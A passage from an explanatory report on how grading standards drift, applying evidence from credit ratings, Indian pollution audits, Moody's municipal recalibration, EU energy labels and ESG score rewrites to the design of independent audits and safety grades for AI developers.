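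The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document that sets out four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak filter would pass if it blocked only what its designers meant it to block.

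Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or testing method and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law as the technology develops.

| | Anthropic's yearly review | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is assessed** | Anthropic | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The six companies that signed |
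| **Against what** | The main procedures in its own policy | The adequacy of their own risk management | Whether controls work as intended |
| **By whom** | An outside reviewer that Anthropic commissions | Whoever the company makes responsible | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| **How often** | About once a year | At least once a year | No set interval |
| **Grade** | None | None | None |
| **Who can change the standard** | Anthropic's board | The EU's AI Office oversees revisions of the Code; companies revise their own frameworks | The companies, at joint meetings |

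Yearly audits may be frequent enough for some findings but not others. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a company's governance to stay valid longest and those about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits.

Lawmakers may add more rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes what he calls an early outline of legislation, which would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators of this kind, so the evidence used in audits could change before any law changes the standard.

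### When best practice gets worse

If "best practice" means what most leading companies do, it can become weaker as well as stricter. Suppose five of nine companies run a certain test, and an auditor treats it as best practice because the majority do. If two of them stop, only three still run it, and the auditor may no longer require it. The two companies would then have helped to excuse themselves from the test without any lawmaker approving the change.

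Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies in its July 2026 index ran such trials for the flagship models it assessed. An auditor who derives best practice from what companies do would find nothing wrong with this, but one who derives it from what researchers know how to do could fault all nine.

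German law distinguishes three standards for technology. The "generally accepted rules of technology" are what most practitioners already follow, while the "state of the art" refers to the most advanced methods that work in practice, even if few people use them. The strictest, the "state of science and technology", can require precautions that are not yet technically feasible, in which case the authorities must refuse permission. AI auditors could make a similar distinction. If a contract or law refers only to "best practice", the auditor should list the specific practices used as the benchmark and date the list. A company that fails the following year can then see whether it has cut back its own practices or its competitors have improved theirs.

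### When the same safeguards should earn a lower grade

A company that puts the same safeguards around a more capable model can rightly get a lower grade, because a developer's conduct includes the systems it builds. Anthropic's policy recommends requirements for the whole industry that rise with models' capabilities. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, and for models that could replace rare experts in designing new weapons, security strong enough to stop most attacks by the most capable states.

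A rating body can raise its requirements in this way without changing its standard, as long as it publishes the schedule in advance. Let *s* be the strength of a developer's safeguards, *k* the capability of its models, and *R*(*k*) the safeguards required at that capability. The grade then depends on the margin

*m* = *s* − *R*(*k*)

If *k* rises and *s* stays the same, the margin shrinks and the grade may fall. The standard has drifted only if the rating body changes *R* itself or the margin needed for a grade.

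Suppose a rating body gives a developer a B if its safeguards score meets the requirement for its models' capability level, a C if it falls short by up to 10 points and a D if it falls short by more. In the first year an invented developer, Tarn, scores 60 and its models are at level 2, which requires 55, so it gets a B. In the second year Tarn improves its score to 66, but its models reach level 3, and the rating body raises the requirement for that level from 75 to 80. Tarn therefore gets a D, though it would have got a C under the old requirement.

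| | Safeguards | Requirement | Margin | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 55 | +5 | B |
| Second year, old schedule | 66 | 75 | −9 | C |
| Second year, new schedule | 66 | 80 | −14 | D |

Tarn's rating fell from B to C because it built a more dangerous model without enough extra protection, but the rating body caused the further drop to D. If the body published only the B and the D, readers would blame Tarn for the whole drop and miss that its safeguards had improved.

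The rating body should therefore print the scores behind each grade and explain any change in the requirement. For example: "The grade is D. The safeguards score rose from 60 to 66. The required score rose from 55 to 80, 20 points because the models reached level 3 and 5 because we revised the schedule. Under the old schedule, the grade would have been C."

One objection is that such grades are unfair to the leading developers. A company with weak models and a safeguards score of 41 could get a B if its level required only 40, while Tarn gets a D with 66. That result is right if the grade is meant to measure whether a company's protection is adequate for what it has built, though it would be wrong as a ranking of effort or skill. Publishing the safeguards score separately gives customers a number to look at if they want to know which company has the better security team.

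Measuring capability is a more serious problem, because a developer could improve its grade by making its models look weaker, either by testing them half-heartedly or by rewording a threshold so that they fall below it. The rating body should use its own definition of each level and, where possible, outside tests. If the evidence leaves the level uncertain, the body can publish both possible grades. With Tarn's new safeguards, level 2 would mean a B and level 3 a D, a gap large enough to justify paying for a better test.

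Developers may also argue that the requirement should be lower when competitors already offer equally dangerous models, since another such model adds little harm. That argument can be relevant to a regulator deciding whether a ban would help. But if a rating body accepted it, every company's grade could improve as soon as enough of them became careless. The body could report the added risk as a separate finding and leave competitors' models out of *R*(*k*).

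The schedule will sometimes need revision for good reasons. Researchers may discover that a safeguard is easier to defeat than they thought, which calls for a higher requirement at the same level of capability. Better defences outside the company may justify a lower requirement. Anthropic's recommended security levels depend on how capable the strongest plausible attackers are, so the same model could need more protection a year later. In each case the rating body should treat the change as a revision of the standard, even though it follows from new facts, and should grade at least one year's conduct under both the old and new schedules.

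## Competition, payment and the strictness of rating bodies

A grade can also become easier to earn even if nobody revises the standard behind it. This can happen when companies choose and pay their own raters, as borrowers have done with credit rating agencies since the early 1970s. Before that, the agencies charged investors for ratings, but cheap photocopying probably made it harder to stop buyers from sharing them. Most of the evidence on how payment affects raters' strictness comes from the credit rating industry and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

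### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp explained in 2009 how published ratings can be too high even when no rater lies. Several raters each form an unbiased opinion, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The client sees the opinions and publishes only the best one, a practice economists call rating shopping.

Suppose an invented developer, Fenwick, deserves 70 points out of 100, and a B starts at 72. Every auditor that examines Fenwick is equally likely to give it 64, 70 or 76, independently of the others. Each auditor is right on average, but the score that Fenwick publishes depends on how many it consults:

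| Auditors consulted | Average published score | Chance of a B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 33% |
| 2 | 72.7 | 56% |
| 3 | 74 | 70% |

If the market grows from one auditor to three, Fenwick's chance of a B more than doubles without any change in its conduct. This is standard drift, but regrading old case files would not reveal it, because each auditor would score them as before. Readers could subtract 4 points from the published score only if they knew that Fenwick had consulted three auditors and how much auditors usually disagree.

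Borrowers had paid for ratings for decades before ratings became inflated in the years leading up to the 2008 financial crisis, so payment alone does not explain the timing. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute it to financial products becoming more complex. Honest raters disagree more about a product that is hard to assess, which makes shopping for ratings more profitable. If the three possible scores for Fenwick were 58, 70 and 82, the best score from three auditors would average 78 instead of 74. If all auditors made the same errors, Fenwick would gain nothing by consulting more of them.

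### Raters with a reason to exaggerate

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that raters are honest. In its model, a rater announces its fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating. The client then decides whether to pay for publication. A rater that thinks the investment is bad may therefore have to call it good to earn its fee, but it loses some of its reputation if the investment later fails.

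Suppose a rater earns a $300,000 fee for a favorable rating, and a visible failure would cost it $4 million in future business. If a bad investment has a 10% chance of failing, the expected loss from praising it is $400,000, which is more than the fee, so the rater does better to be honest. At 5%, the expected loss is only $200,000, and the rater profits from exaggerating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that raters are more likely to inflate ratings in boom times, when failures are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value. Raters also have more reason to please large or regular clients.

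In the basic model, two raters are less efficient than one under a broad range of assumptions. A second rater gives investors more information, but it also gives the client another chance to shop for a favorable rating. The result depends on having enough trusting investors, because sophisticated ones understand the conflict of interest and allow for it.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main agencies under which clients would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the incentive to exaggerate, but clients can still shop for the best rating. Fenwick could pay three auditors in advance and publish only the highest score. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want raters' opinions disclosed automatically. If all three scores were public, they would again average 70 over many cases, and readers would learn more than they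 could from one auditor.

Both remedies have weaknesses. A rater that has already collected its fee has less reason to invest in accurate methods, so Bolton and colleagues suggest overseeing its methods too. Compulsory disclosure does not stop a client from hiring only the auditor known to be most lenient, because there is then no unfavourable rating to disclose.

### Fitch's growth and the ratings of its competitors

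Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated American credit rating, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the variation in this growth across industries. For example, Fitch's average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but only from 12% to 15% in transport by air, water, truck and pipeline.

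The study examined how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch gained market share in an industry. Its regressions controlled for measures of each firm's condition. They also included industry fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between industries such as utilities and retailers, and year fixed effects, which remove changes that affected every industry alike.

Where Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well. Where Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, the safer class. Where the share was high (at the 75th percentile), they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one version of the analysis, but they would mean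 that the most important threshold in credit rating had become much less informative about the risk of default.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate practically all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so a borrower cannot suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. An agency that expects lower future profits has less to lose by disappointing investors. In the numerical example above, if competition halved the future business at stake to $2 million, exaggeration would be profitable even with a 10% chance of failure.

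The finding could also be misleading if Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were already changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and industry profits or demand for debt. Accounting data predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries were apparently not harder to assess. They also repeated the analysis using market shares predicted from Fitch's 1995 position, which later events could not have influenced.

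*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, controlling for unobserved industry effects, and found no sign that competition had inflated ratings. Results for government debt are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, covering 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found signs that regulatory pressure makes agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

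Evidence on payment points more clearly to a conflict of interest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### Credit standards that became stricter

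Borrowers also paid for ratings during long periods in which the agencies seem to have become stricter. *The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt* (Blume, Lim and MacKinlay, 1998) studies American firms from 1978 to 1995, when downgrades had come to outnumber upgrades, to find out whether the firms had become riskier or the agencies stricter. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2014) examines a similar question for 1985 to 2009.

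Both studies compare firms that look alike on paper but received their ratings in different years. In simplified form, the rating of firm *i* in year *t* is

*R*ᵢₜ = *β* × *X*ᵢₜ + *α*ₜ + error

where *X* stands for measured characteristics such as debt, profits and size, *β* for the weight that agencies give them, and *α*ₜ for an adjustment common to all firms in that year. If *α* falls, a firm with the same figures receives a lower rating than before. Blume, Lim and MacKinlay found that it had fallen. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo put the drop in their period at three notches on average, which is the distance from A+ to BBB+.

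The method cannot control for factors the researchers did not measure. Suppose foreign competition makes firms' future profits less certain, and agencies notice this but the accounting data do not show it. If the extra risk justifies a rating two notches lower, *α* falls by two notches even though the agencies have not changed their standard. Only one notch of a measured three-notch drop would then come from added strictness.

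Hidden risk should eventually lead to more defaults, so defaults offer a partial check. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo report that defaults declined over the period they studied, so greater risk probably does not explain the whole drop in ratings. Investors also charged lower interest rates to the firms that had lost most from the stricter standards than to other firms with the same rating, apparently because they regarded those firms as safer than their ratings suggested.

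These findings don't necessarily conflict with Becker and Milbourn's. Suppose ratings for similar firms fell by 3 notches in industries where Fitch stayed small and by 2.5 where it grew. A study that compares years would find that standards had become stricter by about 2.75 notches. A study that compares industries and removes the changes common to all of them would find that competition had loosened standards by half a notch. Both would be right, so even if competition loosens ratings, a rating in a competitive market isn't necessarily easier to get than it was ten years earlier.

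### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Normally, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old rules.

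| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| **Payment** | The plant pays, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| **Repeat checks** | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings without notice |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

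Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors usually charged less, so many were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system to measure how inaccurate ordinary auditors were. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they showed compliance without looking unusual.

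The reform reduced the share of false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and shrank the average gap between auditors' readings and the repeat checks by 50 to 70%. The result also held within audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, so the improvement came from the changed incentives rather than from a better group of auditors.

Plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

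Someone reading only the audit reports could easily have missed this success. More truthful auditing raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the repeat checks, while actual pollution fell by about as much. If both changes happened at a plant at the same time, its reported figure would barely move, and only the repeat checks would show that the plant had become cleaner and its auditor more honest.

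The old system already had safeguards often proposed for auditors elsewhere. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports. These rules did not prevent widespread misreporting while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Non-experimental evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If auditors were not randomly assigned to clients, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. An important difference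 for AI is that two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safety culture is sound, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. A repeat check of an AI developer would therefore need to separate bias from honest disagreement.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Organisations that assess AI developers are currently funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under the usual confidential contracts, companies sometimes do not disclose who carried out an assessment. Companies can also influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it, and how much they publish. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company has shopped for a favourable assessor.

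Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the result, but they say this is not enough because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. Dependence on access creates a similar pressure even without payment. A non-profit that tests models before release needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next one, so it may soften a finding or leave it out. A central fund like Gujarat's would solve the payment problem but not the access problem, unless the rules also guaranteed access.

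The small number of experts makes independence harder to secure. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The non-profit METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had between 15 and 20. The shortage can also weaken legal duties. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to obtain independent outside evaluations, but only to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators.

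Many of these experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. A former employee of the company could likewise help with a narrow technical task without leading the audit.

Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would get 11% of its fees from each if they all paid the same amount. With four such clients, the share would be 25%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Auditors could also stay below the existing limits by taking on other kinds of work, though consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest.

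They list several other possible sources of payment: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the industry. They do not recommend one, because evidence on these models is scarce, but they call for progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026. The fund would be closest to the arrangement in Gujarat if the regulator also chose the auditors. If developers chose them, a lenient auditor would still attract more work.

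Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, and Brundage and colleagues call them natural clients for auditors. But that reason applies only to losses the insurer would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

Even organisations that promote independent auditing have ties to the industry. Brundage reports in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and that five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. No donor provides most of its money, and by publishing these ties AVERI lets readers judge them. It plans pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

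### The case for more auditors

Despite the danger that developers will shop for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of AI auditors. They expect competition to encourage cheaper and more secure methods, and they worry that a few regular auditors could share the same blind spot. An auditor that misses a flaw at one company may also miss it at the others it audits.

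Competition can also strengthen the incentive to be accurate. Becker and Milbourn acknowledge a theory that a firm fears for its reputation only if its customers can go elsewhere. They cite research on ratings of insurance companies, where the arrival of a second agency made ratings more informative, and on stock analysts, where competition had good effects. But the investors who use analysts' recommendations pay the analysts indirectly and benefit from accuracy. An AI auditor that competes for developers' business may instead have to please the companies it judges.

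Gujarat's reformed audit system used many auditors but didn't let plants choose among them. In the second year, the researchers randomly assigned plants to 27 audit firms, matching the number of plants to each firm's capacity. More firms wanted to take part than the researchers needed, probably because the pay was good.

A similar lottery for AI developers would be harder to run. An audit that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and corporate governance needs several kinds of specialist, and few organisations employ them all. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire subcontractors or form a consortium, so a lottery might have to assign whole teams.

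A larger pool of auditors also needs oversight. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage warns that if demand for audits grows too fast, auditors could produce many poor ones to meet deadlines and make a profit. He and his colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would set standards, check the quality of audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. If it regraded a random sample of every auditor's cases, it could also identify which auditors were unusually lenient and whether developers were switching to them.

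## What follows when grade boundaries are revised

A rating body can change the meaning of a grade openly and all at once by moving the boundaries between grades, whereas a lenient auditor changes it gradually and usually out of sight. In April and May 2010, Moody's raised most of its ratings of American state and local governments by up to three steps, while saying that none of them had become a safer borrower. Because the change had nothing to do with the governments' finances, economists could use it to measure the effect of a new grade by itself.

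### A new scale for municipal bonds

American states, cities and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds. Until 2010, Moody's graded these bonds on a separate scale that measured "distance to distress", meaning how close a government was to needing outside help to avoid default. It graded companies and foreign governments on its global scale, which measures expected loss (the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lenders would then lose). Local governments rarely default, so many had a lower grade than a company that was no more likely to repay.

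In its guidance on the change, Moody's (2010) explained the conversion. Analysts compared a sample of municipal borrowers with companies, banks and foreign governments, wrote conversion rules for each type of bond, and applied the rules to about 70,000 ratings. For general obligation bonds, which a government backs with its taxing power, the rules were:

| Old municipal rating | New global rating | Steps up |
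|---|---|---|
| Aaa | Aaa | 0 |
| Aa1 | Aaa or Aa1 | 0–1 |
| Aa2 | Aa1 | 1 |
| Aa3 | Aa2 | 1 |
| A1 | Aa2 | 2 |
| A2 | Aa3 | 2 |
| A3 | A1 | 2 |
| Baa1 | A1 | 3 |
| Baa2 | A2 | 3 |
| Baa3 | A3 or Baa1 | 2–3 |
| Ba1 and below | No change | 0 |

Nobody can convert the new ratings back without the old list, because borrowers at Aa3 and A1 both became Aa2, and those at A3 and Baa1 both became A1. Lower down the scale, the rules also widened the gap between borrowers formerly rated Baa3 and Ba1 from one step to three or four. A later slip in a government's finances that would once have lowered its rating by one step could therefore lower it by three or four.

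In its *Frequently Asked Questions About The Recalibration Of U.S. Municipal Ratings* (2010), Moody's acknowledged that the meaning of its ratings had changed but denied that the higher ratings were upgrades. It published the old and new ratings side by side, marked each new rating "change in scale" in its records, and left them out of its quarterly count of upgrades. An attentive investor therefore had the information needed to discount the change.

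### Cheaper borrowing without better credit

Investors responded when Moody's moved municipal bonds to a new rating scale. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, compared bonds whose ratings rose with bonds whose ratings stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences common to both groups. If interest rates fall by 0.5 percentage points on the first group and by 0.4 on the second, the new rating is estimated to have lowered rates by 0.1 percentage points. According to a summary for investment professionals by Houben (2019), the prices of upgraded bonds rose on the dates when Moody's applied the new scale, interest rates changed most for the bonds with the largest upgrades, and the upgraded governments could borrow more cheaply. Changes in the governments' finances or in how easily investors could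 trade the bonds did not explain the result.

*The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, a 2015 draft by Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, traced the financial effects further. The first two rows of the table compare individual bond issues. The other rows compare a county where Moody's had upgraded every borrower with one where it had upgraded none.

| Outcome | Difference after the new scale |
|---|---|
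| Interest rate on a new bond issue | About 0.1 percentage points lower |
| Size of a new bond issue | About 11% larger |
| Total new bonds in the county | About 22% more |
| Local government jobs | About 6% more |
| Private jobs | About 3% more |
| Total wages and salaries | About 10% more |

Lower interest rates alone could hardly have paid for this. The average bond issue was $4.5 million, so a rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves $4,500 a year. Most of the effect must have come from additional borrowing. In the version published two years later, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017) write that local governments spent more because the higher rating had expanded their capacity to borrow. Each additional dollar of spending raised local income by an estimated $1.90, and each job cost about $20,000 a year.

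The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. As a check, the draft compared Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds, since that agency had not changed its scale, and found no difference between the two groups. But Fitch rescaled many of its own municipal ratings in the same weeks, which may have caused some of the effect. The estimated effect on private jobs fell from about 3% to 1% when the draft included only counties with borrowers that Moody's rated. A 10% gain in wages also seems large, given that ratings on new issues had risen by only about half a step more in the upgraded group than in the other.

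Researchers disagree about why investors reacted. Cornaggia and colleagues concluded that investors still rely on ratings to judge credit risk, apart from any rule that requires it. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* objects that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and published the conversion rules before applying them. If investors were using ratings as information, most of the price change should have come when Moody's published the rules. A reaction on the day the letter grades changed looks more like a fixation on the grades themselves.

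If investors learned from the new scale that municipal bonds were safer than their old letter grades suggested, the lower interest rates corrected an earlier mistake. If investors merely reacted to the letters, a rating body's explanatory note will do little to prevent the same reaction to the next revision. The timing suggests that at least part of the effect was a reaction to the letters. Many municipal bonds belong to private individuals, who are less likely than professional investors to read a rating agency's methodology.

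### Notices, elections and missing accounts

The change also had legal effects. Municipal borrowers commonly promise to notify investors of certain events, including material rating changes. In the legal alert *Municipal Securities Issuers May Need to File Material Event Notices* (2010), the law firm Foley & Lardner warned that the new scale might trigger this duty for nearly every issuer, and that it could apply even to an issuer that did not know its rating had changed. Moody's did not plan to write to borrowers individually and left them to decide whether a notice was necessary. Thousands of officials therefore had to work out whether a change that Moody's refused to call an upgrade was a rating change under their own agreements.

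The National Association of Bond Lawyers expected investors to be confused as well. In its letter to regulators, *Proposed Notice Regarding Ratings Recalibration* (2010), it suggested publicly warning investors to check the current rating with the agencies before buying or selling, because the official website for municipal bonds might show an old one.

Voters seem to have reacted too. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* (Cunha, Ferreira and Silva, 2022) found that incumbent parties won a larger share of the vote after the upgrades, partly because local governments could borrow more and partly because voters thought better of their politicians. Governing's *A Facelift for Muni Bonds* (2010) called the higher ratings the financial paradox of the year because state and local governments were facing their worst finances in decades. The Bond Buyer's *Moody's Lifts Up 34 States* reported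 that California's rating rose three steps, the maximum, during a budget crisis.

The effect on disclosure is probably the most worrying for AI ratings. Gillette, Samuels and Zhou (2020) found in *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* that municipalities published less of the financial information they had promised to keep supplying after their ratings were upgraded. The researchers suggest that investors ask fewer questions of borrowers they consider safe. The decline did not occur where the bonds' underwriters knew the borrower well, or where the borrower received federal funding and so faced direct enforcement.

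If an AI rating body lowers its threshold for a B, the change could affect developers' conduct as well as their grades. Customers may ask the newly promoted developers fewer questions, and those developers may then publish less, which would leave weaker evidence for the next edition of the ratings. A law requiring disclosure would help if it were enforced.

### Energy labels with a crowded top

The European Union's energy label for household appliances had the opposite problem, because good grades had become too easy to get. The label originally ran from A to G. As appliances improved, the EU added classes above A, and from 2011 the scale ran from A+++ to D. By 2021, according to the European Commission's *Improved EU energy label* (2021), so many products had reached the top classes that the classes below D were virtually empty, and consumers no longer saw much difference between an A++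 and an A+++.

Adding classes above A helps comparisons over time, because an A can keep the same requirements. But *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label* (2021) notes that consumers may have mistaken an A+ for a top rating when two better classes existed. A rating body with a crowded top grade therefore has to choose between letting an A become mediocre under the old requirements and changing the requirements so that an A remains excellent.

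On 1 March 2021, the EU returned the energy labels on refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and some other products to a scale from A to G, with stricter requirements for the classes. A refrigerator that used to be A+++ could now be a B. The EU defines "rescaling" as making the requirements for a class more stringent, so the term doesn't cover loosening them.

The designers left the new class A empty at first. The Conversation's *Why are the European energy labels changing again?* explains that this gives manufacturers time to improve their products and fill the better classes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) aims for at least ten years to pass before most models reach class A. The Commission must review the label sooner if it expects the technology to improve further and estimates that 30% of the units sold in a product group are in class A, or 50% in A and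 B together. The Conversation gives the trigger as 20% in class A, but the regulation's figures are binding.

Evidence on how people responded is limited. Surveys cited by the Commission suggested that a plain A to G scale was more likely to steer consumers towards efficient products. Most researchers believe that the 2011 label increased the market share of top-rated appliances, but the EU tightened minimum standards at about the same time, which would have had a similar effect. The average energy use of refrigerators sold in France, Poland, Germany and Belgium fell by 3% to 7% between March 2021 and December 2022. The decline began when the new label appeared, but better technology and rising electricity prices could explain much of it.

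EU Monitor reports that before the reform, consumer and environmental groups supported the proposal, while industry groups feared that a major change to the label would discourage efficiency. A company that has spent years developing an A+++ refrigerator may hesitate to invest as much again if the reward is a B. The Council of the EU (2015), however, expected regular rescaling to encourage ever more efficient products by keeping the top classes from filling up.

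An energy label also states how much electricity the appliance uses, so a buyer can ignore the letters and compare an old refrigerator with a new one in kilowatt-hours. AI rating bodies cannot copy this part of the system because a developer's safety has no such physical unit. The nearest substitute is the score behind the grade, but the meaning of that score can change too.

### Past scores that changed afterwards

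Moody's and the EU each changed their grades from a certain date onwards. A rating body can also apply a new method to earlier years. This makes ratings easier to compare across years, but it can make the body's past judgments look better than they were.

Many investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared two copies of company scores for 2011 to 2017 from Refinitiv, a large provider. They downloaded the first copy in September 2018 and the second in September 2020, after Refinitiv announced a new method and also applied it to past years. The median overall score was 18% lower in the second copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the cases in the top tenth of the old scores remained in the top tenth of the new ones.

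The rewriting also changed what the scores seemed to predict. The study combined environmental and social scores and tested whether companies with higher scores later earned better stock returns. In the original data they did not. The estimated effect was 0.001, with a *t*-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 0.06. In the rewritten data, the effect was 0.031 and the *t*-statistic was 2.43, above the value of about 2 that researchers usually require. A typical difference in score (one standard deviation) went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned this extra return by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores did not exist yet.

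An invented case with four companies shows how such a link can appear:

| Company | Original score | Return in the next year | Rewritten score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 60 | 10% | 75 |
| Fir | 60 | 2% | 45 |
| Hazel | 40 | 10% | 55 |
| Larch | 40 | 2% | 25 |

The two companies with the higher original scores, Elm and Fir, earned 6% on average, and so did Hazel and Larch. In the rewritten data, Elm and Hazel have the highest scores and earned 10%, while Fir and Larch earned 2%. The scores now appear to predict returns very well, because the provider raised the scores of companies that had done well and lowered the scores of those that had not.

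Berg and colleagues found that when Refinitiv rewrote its scores, companies whose shares had done better in a given year tended to receive higher environmental and social scores for that year. They suggest a possible motive, which is that investors pay for ESG ratings and prefer those that seem to predict returns. This is plausible but unproven, and the new method could have produced the link by accident. Refinitiv had previously given companies half the available points on certain items they did not report, and the new method gave them none. If companies that reported little also had poor returns, this change would have created a link even if nobody at Refinitiv had looked at share prices.

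Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, Refinitiv also changed 86% of its scores for 2011 to 2017 without announcing it, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. The scores are percentile ranks, so correcting one company's data can shift its competitors' scores, but Berg and colleagues attribute most of the changes to the way Refinitiv combined the data. In March 2020, Refinitiv had promised not to change scores more than three years old. It later extended the period to five years and began selling a separate record of the scores as investors originally saw them.

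Later work supports the original scores over the rewritten ones. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) examined ESG ratings from seven providers, covering more than 16,000 stocks from 2001 to 2020, and found very little evidence that the ratings were related to returns.

The same error could easily arise in a test of whether AI safety grades predict incidents. Suppose a rating body gave two developers a B in 2026, and one of them had a serious accident in 2027. The body then revises its method, reassesses both developers and lowers the 2026 grade of the one that had the accident to a D. A researcher who later downloads the data will see a D for that developer and a B for the other. The grades would seem to have predicted the accident, even though customers saw a B for both developers before it happened.

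A rating body can still restate old results by republishing them as they would stand under the new method. But it should use only evidence available at the original date, have it scored by people who do not know what happened next, and leave the original grade in the record. Reviewers will often remember a well-known accident, so even a careful restatement is weaker evidence of a grade's predictive power than the grade published at the time.

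### Ten developers and a higher threshold

Suppose a rating body gives an A from 85 points, a B from 70, a C from 60 and a D below that. It then raises the minimum for a B to 77. The ten developers it rates behave exactly as they did the year before, and their scores don't change.

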